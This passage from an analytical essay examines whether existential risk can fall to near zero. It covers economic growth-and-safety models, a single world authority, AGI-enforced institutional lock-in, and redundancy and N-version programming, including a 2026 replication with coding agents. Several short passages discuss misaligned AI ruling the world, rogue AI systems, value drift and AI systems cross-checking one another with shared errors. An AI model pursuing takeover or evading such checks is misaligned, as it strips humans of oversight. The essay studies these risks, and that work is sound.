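| ε below β | Risk falls towards zero | Risk falls towards zero | Risk falls towards zero |
| ε moderately above β | Risk grows without limit | Risk falls towards zero | Risk levels off, so catastrophe is certain |
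| ε far above β | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

Where risk falls towards zero, it falls exponentially, which is fast enough to leave a positive chance of surviving forever. The "best" share maximizes the welfare of people who discount the future by about 2% a year, so the result doesn't require unusual concern for later generations.

The line between "moderately" and "far" depends on how productive research is. In the model, population growth raises output per person by supplying more researchers. If each 1% of population growth eventually adds s% to output per person, catastrophe is certain once (ε − β)/β exceeds s, because even putting nearly everyone to work on safety can't stop the risk from rising. Estimates of s run from 0.5 to 2, and Aschenbrenner thought this case "surprisingly possible". With s at 0.5, an ε of 0.75 and a β just under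 0.5 would make catastrophe certain.

He thinks ε is probably above β, because technological risk seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety rose from almost nothing. But he found no good data on safety spending.

In his simulation, γ is 1.5 and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. Risk keeps rising for a time and then falls, forming the inverted U of a Kuznets curve. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is 19.3%, so the total risk still to come equals that of about 16 centuries at today's hazard. The full rise and fall takes hundreds or even thousands of years. Risk would probably rise throughout the few centuries around the present, so the prediction is hard to test.

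Two of the model's assumptions are generous. The simulation puts about 5% of today's workers in the safety sector and assumes that the population keeps growing. Thorstad points out that the best demographic models project a shrinking population, though AI researchers could make up for the missing human ones. In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, Ben Snodin thought some common objections to the model were weak and others strong, and that the model should not change readers' views much.

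### When technology itself is the danger

In the later versions of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology. A society that keeps developing passes through each level once, so its cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Going through a dangerous range twice as fast halves the cumulative hazard from that range. Stopping inside it makes catastrophe certain eventually. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

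If advanced technology drives the hazard towards zero quickly enough, faster development brings safety sooner and raises the chance of survival. If the hazard doesn't fall quickly enough, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, although faster development may bring it forward. Either way, speed does not reduce the chance of surviving forever. But this simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, and its authors admit that relying on the model would mean acting on "blind hope".

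They therefore add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. The hazard becomes proportional to A^a × x^b, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that people enjoy. The planner gives up the rest by spending on safety or banning risky products. More technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. They assume that b is larger than a, so society could always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety.

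The planner stops raising consumption when the benefit of another 1% equals the harm from the extra risk. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the harm to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilization's future. If γ is above 1, that value levels off as people get richer, so the hazard has to fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only as 1/t, which is too slow, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a constant level.

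Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation again uses a γ of 1.5 and a current hazard of about 0.1% a year, with technology growing by 2% a year. The hazard peaks at roughly 0.18% a year about 25 years from now, and falls by 0.4% a year in the long run. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak and the 65% are not forecasts.

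The fall in risk requires enormous wealth. For the hazard to fall 10,000-fold, consumption must rise 100 million times if γ is 1.5, 10,000 times if γ is 2, and 100 times if γ is 3. In the simulation, the risk reaches 1 in 100,000 per century after about 2,400 years, when consumption is almost 300 million times today's level.

Growth also can't stop early if wealth is to keep the risk low. If it ended after 1,000 years, people would be about 3,500 times richer than now but would still face a risk of roughly 0.28% per century, which would leave them about a one-in-a-trillion chance of lasting another million years. Under the simulation's assumptions, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time, though not necessarily exponentially. Wealth could therefore explain a large fall in risk over the next thousand years. But exponential growth is unlikely to continue indefinitely, so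 wealth is a poor explanation for a million years of safety unless people value survival much more than the model assumes or find cheaper ways to protect themselves.

### The case for speed and its exceptions

Faster growth helps in these models because it shortens the dangerous period and makes people willing to pay for safety sooner, but the gains are modest. In Aschenbrenner's original simulation, doubling population growth to 2% for 30 years raises the chance of survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. Risk is higher at first, and for hundreds of years the extra growth would look like a mistake. A temporary boom that leaves long-run output unchanged lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, because people run more risk without becoming permanently richer. In the later simulation, jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

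The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. If dangerous technologies speed up while safeguards don't, the chance of survival can fall to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore don't oppose regulating particular technologies. Stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model.

Transition risks, such as an experiment that could go catastrophically wrong the first time anyone tries it, are another exception. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and doubles the total. When development is the only danger, stopping it altogether is the safest choice, because nobody ever runs the remaining experiments.

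Acceleration can be safer when a planner responds to the danger. With the values from the earlier simulation, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever ζ is below 5, provided society is already making sacrifices for safety. Before society starts making those sacrifices, ζ has to be below 1. The limit of 5 depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. It doesn't apply to protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

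In the newest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, growth can be too fast for safety if running experiments faster raises the danger more than proportionally, but the safest rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. The newsletter uses this to argue against slowing down, but the safest rate could be positive and still be lower than the current one. The case for speed is also weakest for AI, the largest danger on Ord's list, because AI looks largely like a transition risk.

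### How much risk a rich society would accept

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the economist Charles Jones, studies the opposite choice, in which stopping the use of advanced AI is perfectly safe and continuing makes people rich. In its simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off.

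Society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on γ:

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
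|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the threshold falls to 5 and society should stop at once in all three cases. Even unlimited wealth doesn't change much when γ is 2 or more. With γ at 2, infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than now, so it could not justify more than a one in seven chance of extinction. But Jones finds that a larger risk could be worth taking if AI also cured diseases and extended lives, because the benefit and the danger would both be measured in years of life.

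In both models, richer people should be more cautious, but caution leads to different actions. A rich society in Jones's model makes itself safe by stopping. A society that already has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses must also keep paying for protection after it stops, or find a way to get rid of the weapons and viruses.

Jones's results also show that a reasonable attitude to risk doesn't guarantee a long future. With γ at 1, the best policy in his model is a gamble that carries almost four times the cumulative hazard allowed for a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Even the 4% gamble carries more than two fifths of the allowed amount.

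### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's original model makes consumption the source of danger. People who think risk is high mostly fear engineered pandemics and AI, which depend on advances in technology rather than on how much people consume. In the model, technology is an input to both the consumption sector and the safety sector, so results proved for risk from consumption may not hold for risk from technology.

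The objection has some force, although a dangerous idea usually does harm only once someone builds or uses it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. The current model answers the complaint about consumption, because technology now raises the hazard directly. But it still assumes that society can bring the hazard as low as it likes by giving up enough consumption. If a few people could build a deadly virus with cheap equipment, a rich country might spend almost everything it had and still face some risk.

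Thorstad's second objection is that safety technology can be dangerous. Current technology couldn't stop a large asteroid, however much labour was added, so full protection requires new technology to deflect one. He cites Ord's view that developing it may do more harm than good, because people could misuse it. Asteroids are a very small part of the total risk, but research on dangerous viruses has the same problem, because work on a vaccine can also show how to make a virus worse. In the later model, this is a reason to doubt that b is larger than a. If b isn't larger, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero.

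His third objection is that real societies don't choose the best level of safety. Protection against extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits no matter who pays, so each country would prefer that others pay. Election cycles and ordinary biases make societies neglect the distant future even more. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. But Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that current work on AI safety is insufficient for the size of the risk.

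Aschenbrenner had made the same point in 2019. He said his curve did not predict what any particular country would do, and he defended the best allocation as a rough guide to what future institutions would aim for. According to the later paper, slowing technology would reduce total risk only if policy failed severely and for a long time.

A failure of that size is easy to imagine, since a country with 5% of the world's people might value survival at only a twentieth of its worth to the world. If governments did this, serious spending on safety would begin at least 90 years later in the later simulation. The hazard would eventually fall at the same rate as before, but from a much higher level, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would drop from 65% to less than 5%.

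### Wisdom and better institutions

If Sagan was right that the underlying problem is a lack of wisdom, greater wisdom could end the danger. Thorstad quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice declines and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. He argues that humanity as a whole could become more patient even if the average person did not, because institutions can behave differently from their members.

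Thorstad mainly complains that these accounts give few details and don't explain why wisdom should grow dramatically or how it would lead to a sudden and lasting fall in risk. He does try to work out how much unity could achieve. A country with 5% of the world's population already has reason to care about a twentieth of the people a catastrophe would kill, so if all countries acted as one, it could give at most 20 times as much importance to preventing catastrophe.

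Thorstad says that many countries have at least 5% of the world's people, but only India and China do. The factor would be about 24 for the United States and more than 100 for Britain. The calculation also leaves out dangers that exist because countries are divided. States build nuclear arsenals largely out of fear of one another, so a united world might have far fewer weapons to guard against. But unity during the Covid pandemic was short-lived, which is a reason not to count on lasting unity.

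Even so, a twentyfold stronger incentive falls far short of what a long future requires, which is to cut risk about 20,000-fold, from 20% per century to 1 in 100,000. Risk would also fall by a smaller factor than the incentive rises, because each further reduction costs more. If safety spending worked as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a twentyfold stronger incentive would cut risk about elevenfold, to around 2% per century, which is still 2,000 times too high.

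Patience could add much more. At a discount rate of 2% a year, an endless future at today's standard of living is worth only 50 years of the present. A government that weighted every generation equally would value a million-year future 20,000 times as much. Thorstad agrees that citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make governments somewhat more patient, but he doubts voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

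In the same simulation, the full 20,000-fold cut would need an incentive about 250,000 times as strong. Perfect unity and perfect patience together could just about provide it, but a society at today's level of wealth would have to live on less than 1% of what it could consume. Growth would make that sacrifice easier, and a ban on a few especially dangerous kinds of research might achieve part of the cut at a small fraction of the cost.

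## The case that one transition can end the danger

A stabilizing transition would have to succeed only once. It would move civilization into a condition where catastrophe is very unlikely and would stay so whether or not growth continued. Wealth, by contrast, keeps lowering risk only while people keep getting richer.

### Two ways out of the dangerous period

Suppose that in each century of a dangerous period, a civilization has a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of reaching permanent safety. In the other 70% of cases it enters the next century still in danger and faces the same odds. Its chance of reaching safety sooner or later is

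0.2 + (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.7² × 0.2) + … = 0.2/0.3,

or two in three. More generally, if catastrophe comes at rate r and safety at rate s, the chance is s/(r + s). It doesn't depend on how long the future is. A 10% risk that recurred forever would make catastrophe certain, but this one lasts only about 330 years on average.

The chance of reaching safety before a catastrophe depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If the rate of reaching safety is twice the rate of catastrophe, the chance is two in three, and halving both rates doesn't change it. Doubling the rate of reaching safety or halving the rate of catastrophe raises the chance to 80%. A 90% chance requires the rate of reaching safety to be nine times the rate of catastrophe. At Thorstad's 20% risk per century, a civilization would have to be on course to reach safety within about 50 years.

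The transition itself may also be dangerous. If one attempt in ten ends in catastrophe, the chance of reaching safety falls from 67% to 60%. Waiting to make the attempt safer prolongs exposure to the other dangers. With a background risk of 10% per century, a ten-year delay reduces the civilization's chances by about 1%, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of the transition by more than about one percentage point. For AI, Gan points out that a pause removes the danger of training stronger models only while it lasts, and that existing models remain a danger throughout. Safety research done during a pause would also protect later models, but nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk.

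### The risk of falling back

Now suppose that safety isn't permanent, and that a safe civilization has a 0.1% chance per century of falling back into the dangerous period. One relapse in three then ends in catastrophe, and the other two lead back to safety. If q is the relapse rate, the long-run hazard is about

q × r/(r + s),

or 1 in 3,000 per century here. A civilization that has reached safety can expect to last only about 300,000 years.

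| Chance of relapse per century | Expected lifetime after reaching safety | Chance of lasting another million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31,000 years | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 0.1% | 300,000 years | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 3 million years | 72% |
| 0.001% | 30 million years | 97% |

For civilization to have a 90% chance of lasting another million years, the transition must be very close to irreversible, with a chance of relapse of no more than about 1 in 32,000 per century. That is three times the limit on the chance of catastrophe, because civilization recovers from two relapses in three.

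A stable condition can still be dangerous. In one online discussion of AI risk, a commenter asked why humanity couldn't settle into arrangements that hold the risk at around 1% per century, much as it lives with nuclear weapons today. The model allows this. Such a world would last about 10,000 years on average, so an argument for a million-year future has to show that the risk in the stable condition would be very low.

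### A single authority

One candidate transition is to a world with no rival powers. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence or supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation.

The concept of a singleton is broader than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. People in a singleton could still pursue their own goals, as they do in a liberal democracy. A machine in charge might only enforce a few background rules, and people might barely notice it in daily life.

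A singleton's main attraction is that it could solve coordination problems. States in an arms race may all prefer to stop, but none wants to stop alone. A singleton would have no rivals to race against. It would also face no foreign enemies, and Bostrom thinks it might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could prevent internal challenges. In the model, it would lower both the risk of catastrophe and the chance of relapse.

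Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international organizations, and to the possibility that one group will gain a decisive lead in AI or another technology. The trend is weak evidence, since it could continue without ever producing a single authority. The technological lead is a more specific reason, but it depends on how quickly the leader pulls away and whether others can catch up.

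He also warns that a singleton would make everyone's future depend on a single system. If one country is badly run today, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its people or show them that something better is possible. Under a bad singleton, there would be no one outside to do these things. Trying to create one by force, while other great powers still exist, could itself cause a catastrophe.

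### How an institution might last

No ruler has ever made a regime permanent, so the argument also depends on a mechanism for doing so. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first circulated in 2022, proposes one based on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lock-in is the point after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and its argument doesn't require superintelligence.

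They first claim that AGI would make it possible to preserve complicated goals without losing information. Written rules can't do this, because they don't settle cases their authors never imagined. Nobody can find out, for example, what the writers of the Bible would have thought about a new technology. An institution could instead store minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that had learned in detail what the founders meant, and consult them in hard cases. If it used error correction and kept copies in many places, only a worldwide disaster or deliberate action could destroy the record. The goals could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons or honouring a particular religion.

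Finnveden and colleagues also argue that an institution could pursue such goals faithfully, because AI systems could do all the work it needs to survive, whereas human institutions depend on people who also want other things. This assumes that people solve the alignment problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues admit that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other humans. But they think an institution that wanted to last would only need to solve an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and their goals would only have to roughly match the founders'. The institution could also use slow and expensive checks, because it could stop anyone else from using cheaper, unaligned systems.

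They think this version can probably be solved with enough time and investment, but don't predict that it will be solved in time. If it isn't, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. In the two-exit model, such a failure leads to catastrophe rather than another century of ordinary danger. Aligned systems might also change their goals as they learn, and the institution would have to detect and correct those changes.

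Finally, they claim that the institution could prevent others from disrupting it, provided it began with uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or settling space outside its control. The main remaining limits would be alien civilizations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and any physical event that affected the whole universe.

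But an institution could survive a disaster that kills the people in it. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an AI civilization could use nuclear power to get through years of darkness after an asteroid impact, and that biological pandemics wouldn't threaten it. Either disaster could kill every human. For humanity to be safe, protecting people has to be one of the goals the institution preserves.

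### How confident its authors are

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption are solid. They are less certain that the goals would be pursued faithfully. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every way that goals might drift.

They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve this by stopping all technological and social change. This is also one of the least attractive kinds of stability, since permanent stagnation could itself destroy most of humanity's potential. Lasting for trillions of years would require leaving Earth, and might involve meeting aliens. They think stability for that long is more likely than not to be possible if aliens don't interfere, and they put the overall probability that it is possible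 at 20% or more.

That 20% is uncertainty about what kind of world we live in, so it doesn't compound. If people can build such an institution, and the odds in the two-exit model are right, they have a two in three chance of reaching that degree of stability. If they can't build one, they can't reach it this way. If we take the 20% at face value, the overall chance is about 13%. It would be much higher for a future of only a few million years.

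### Other routes to a low risk

The EA Forum's entry on the length of the time of perils reproduces a list of mechanisms from Shulman's *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022). Besides wealth, biological defences and AI, the list includes technology that protects neutral countries from nuclear winter, local production that lets supply chains regrow after a disaster, and settlements in space that would survive a disaster on Earth.

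Shulman was answering a post that put humanity's expected remaining lifetime at 8,200 years, which implies a constant risk of about 1.2% per century. The post argued that old threats persist, that people keep creating new ones, and that causing great harm keeps getting easier. Shulman replied that the world would probably keep shifting between situations until it reached a stable one. He thought civilization was more than 50% likely to reach a very safe one. He estimated the risk there at about one in a million per century, roughly the rate at which he expected encounters with aliens. He left aside the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone could shut down.

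At a risk of one in a million per century, a civilization could expect to last 100 million years. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a risk that low would add about 10,000 years to humanity's expected lifetime, more than the post's entire estimate. This is why Shulman said the estimate depends on near-certainty that civilization will never reach such a condition. This calculation doesn't show that civilization probably will reach it, and neither do the items on his list. Those items would have to work together, because a single danger left at 0.1% per century would make a million-year future very unlikely.

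Another commenter doubted that friendly AI could always hold off hostile AI, and put the risk from this alone at perhaps 1–5% per century. Shulman answered that once friendly systems had multiplied across the solar system, a new rogue system would be vastly outnumbered and would find no spare resources to grow on. He thought the solar system could support trillions of friendly systems for every living human. He added that states could prevent war by having jointly inspected AI systems enforce their treaties. Outnumbering rogue systems works against a lone rogue, but not against a flaw that all the trusted systems share.

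### How likely a lasting order is

Finnveden and colleagues stress that feasibility doesn't make any of this likely. MacAskill takes up the question of likelihood in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he imagines a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give the AGI control over the military and the police, and store copies of the AGI in several places. It could also periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

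He thinks it "reasonably likely" that a single power or alliance will dominate the world within decades of AGI. Such a system wouldn't require dominance, because a country could set one up within its own borders, and two countries could use one to enforce a treaty. If settled star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claimed them first might keep them indefinitely.

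MacAskill doesn't estimate how long an institution of this kind would last. His one overall estimate is that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the long-run future, counting both good and bad outcomes. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

An institution wouldn't have to be permanent at the start. MacAskill describes a government that makes itself secure for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such stages would last more than a million years. If each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 17%. At 99% per stage it would be 84%, and a 90% chance overall would require about 99.4% per stage. Extending the period from a million years to a billion would add only ten more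 stages. If the chance of failure per stage stayed constant, the risk per year would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the institution's age. The institution would still fail eventually, but its chances of surviving any finite period could be good.

The scheme works only if each stage makes the next one safer to the same degree. A government that could secure itself for ten years might find it much harder to do so for another 20. Finnveden and colleagues argue that leaders may still have strong reasons to begin, because AI could speed up technological change and shifts in power so much that people would need a far more stable society just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Extending that stability might then take little extra effort.

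Finnveden and colleagues also argue that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable condition, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues similarly in *Weak point in "most important century"* that a society that rejects lock-in keeps getting chances to choose it later, and once it does, it may never get a chance to reverse the choice. He thinks technology could remove many of the things that have kept societies changing, including ageing, the turnover of generations and the limits on what governments can monitor. Military competition may be harder to remove, but it could end if one power got far enough ahead or if the major powers agreed to divide up space. Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his series of essays on the importance of this century, and says he is "far from confident"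 in his reasoning about it.

### Stable but bad

The argument that society will eventually settle into a stable state doesn't show which state that will be, and extinction is stable too. Suppose that a quarter of the stable outcomes in the two-exit model are bad enough to count as existential catastrophes. Each century then has a 10% chance of destruction, a 5% chance of a bad lock-in and a 15% chance of a good one. Some kind of civilization still survives in two cases out of three, but the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe falls to one half.

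MacAskill worries most about dictators. People who seek and win that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and they never have to hear a moral argument they dislike. If rulers could also choose what later generations wanted, they might not even need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. A well-meaning order could also fail. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a future in which rising consumption increases existential risk, but people fix the values of advanced AI before they realize this. They might then underestimate the danger and never act on it.

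Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, could change. They note that some stability may even be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. But the same processes could also be used to remove the protections, and the risk of catastrophe will stay near zero only if such relapses are very rare.

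Rethink Priorities thinks it is reasonable to give low credence to the version of the time of perils hypothesis in which AI ends the danger, and suggests that relying on this version alone could mean acting on probabilities below 1%. Some of the premises it lists, about ethics and how good the future would be, matter for deciding how to spend money but not for whether civilization survives. The premise most directly related to survival is that well-aligned AI could deal with all the other dangers.

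### Thorstad and the AI argument

Thorstad's objections to relying on growing wealth and wisdom don't rule out AI ending the danger, because *High risk, low reward* sets AI aside. In an online discussion of his argument, he accepted that the case for reducing existential risk might depend heavily on the view that AI will end the danger.

The closest Thorstad has come to an answer is *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that improvements get harder to find, that progress runs into bottlenecks, and that physical limits slow it down. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he also mentions work disputing the argument that AI systems would tend to seek power.

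If he is right about growth, one group is less likely to gain the decisive lead that Bostrom describes, and one country is less likely to pull far ahead in the way MacAskill expects. Slower growth would do less damage to the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, which requires only human-level AI and doesn't specify how quickly the institution would appear. Slower progress would also weaken one of the main reasons for fearing AI, as Thorstad points out, so it could lower both the risk of catastrophe and the chance of reaching safety. Suppose that, per century, the risk is 10% and the chance of reaching safety is 20%. The chance of escaping the dangerous period is then two in three, and it stays the same if both figures fall by half. If the risk fell to 5% but the chance of reaching safety fell to 2%, the chance of escape would be 29%.

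## Building reliable systems from unreliable parts

An institution that lasted for millions of years would depend on computers, power plants and settlements that don't last nearly as long. Engineers face a smaller version of this problem whenever a machine has to be more reliable than its components. Their main solution is redundancy, which means installing several copies of each part and replacing the ones that fail. If the copies fail independently, the chance of a breakdown falls exponentially as the number of copies rises.

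### Majority voting

Suppose a computer gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 1% of the time. An operator who runs three such computers and takes the majority answer gets a wrong result only if at least two of them fail. If each fails with probability p, the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

or about 0.03% when p is 1%. With five computers, at least three have to fail, and the chance drops to 0.001%. Each further pair makes failure nearly 30 times rarer. Voting works only if the parts are right more often than not, and it helps little if they are barely better than that. Three computers that are each wrong 40% of the time still produce a wrong majority 35% of the time.

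In a long computation, an early error can spoil everything that follows. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to prevent this by splitting the computation into steps, running each step on several pieces of hardware, and passing the most common output to the next step. According to Forethought's lock-in paper, the hardware this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. With parts that fail 1% of the time, nine copies would complete a million steps with about a 1.2% chance of any error, assuming the process that picks the most common output never failed. A computation a thousand times longer would need only four more copies to do about as well.

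Protecting stored data is cheaper still. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, storing five copies cuts the error rate to 1 in 100,000 per bit but takes five times the space. A good error-correcting code instead spreads information about each bit across many others, so that a computer can work out the damaged bits from the rest. Claude Shannon's noisy channel theorem gives the limit on how much data such a code can store reliably. For each bit of space, it is

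1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of data, or 0.92 when p is 1%. Errors in a long enough message can therefore be as rare as anyone likes at a cost of about 9% extra space. The theorem doesn't explain how to construct the codes, but the best modern ones come close to the limit.

### Repair

Redundancy lasts only if someone keeps restoring it. In ordinary computer memory, each bit has roughly a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. Over a billion years, the average bit in a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would flip five or six times, so a single copy would end up as noise, and so would five copies that nobody maintained.

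Now suppose a computer resets all copies of each bit to the majority value once a day. An error becomes permanent only if most of a bit's copies flip on the same day. With three copies of each bit, about two million bits would still be wrong after a billion years, but with five, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about 1 in 10,000.

The same approach works for fires and earthquakes. Suppose five sites each store a copy of the data, and each site has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed per day. If nobody replaces lost sites, the last one will be gone after about six years on average, and starting with ten sites would add less than two years. If people replace each lost site within a day, the data disappears only if all five are destroyed on the same day. The chance of that is 1 in 10¹⁵ per day, so the data would have a 99.96% chance of lasting a billion years. If each replacement took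 ten days, that chance would fall to about 3%.

Five copies at each of five sites add up to 25 petabytes, a modest amount of storage for an institution's most important records. But the scheme can preserve a civilization's records only if the civilization survives to supply electricity and new hardware for the entire billion years.

### Shared failures

All these figures assume that one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli accept this assumption for physical faults in computers with separate casings, separate power supplies and enough shielding, but not for design flaws. Design flaws come from human reasoning and can appear in every copy. In one of their examples, three programs run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent,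 a system that takes the majority output fails about once in 100 million hours. If the three programs always failed on the same inputs, the system would fail about every 280 hours, as often as a single program.

Engineers call an event or flaw that disables several copies together a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for it is the beta factor model, in which a fraction β of each part's failures disable every copy at once and the rest are independent. However many copies there are, the system can't fail less often than β times p. For parts that fail 1% of the time, the chance that a majority vote fails is:

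| Copies | No shared failures | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 810 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 990 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If 1% of failures are shared, adding copies can't reduce the risk below 0.01%, and copies beyond the fifth barely reduce it at all. Lowering it further requires more reliable parts or fewer shared failures.

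If the five storage sites were lost independently and lost sites were replaced daily, the data would last 2.7 trillion years on average. If 1% of site losses came from events that destroyed all five sites, the average would fall to about 270 years. For the data to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, no more than about one loss in 3.5 million could come from such events.

### Twenty-seven programs

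People who never meet can still cause shared failures by making the same mistake. This matters for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Its supporters hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this by having students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million simulated inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

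The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But as many as eight failed on the same input. Shared failures were so much more common than expected by chance that Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual programming process and too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested whether programs fail independently.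 A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had tested this with 20 programs from four universities, and had also rejected the assumption of independence. A stricter process might still reduce coincident failures, but nobody in the dispute had data showing that it did.

The reply also reports that many of the faults behind coincident failures were different errors, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. The programs failed together because certain inputs were hard to handle. Safeguards with different weaknesses can therefore fail together.

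Voting still helped. Systems of three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.00015%.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Using the original specification, agents built on models from several companies produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

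The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419. Voting left only the failures that programs had in common. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The task called for the smallest circle enclosing three points, but they computed the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger.

### Shared errors in AI models

The AI-run institutions in the lock-in argument would need AI systems to check one another. Forethought's paper suggests that many systems with slightly different backgrounds could judge a question separately and then take a majority vote. Voting would remove random errors but not errors that most of the systems share, and current models share many errors.

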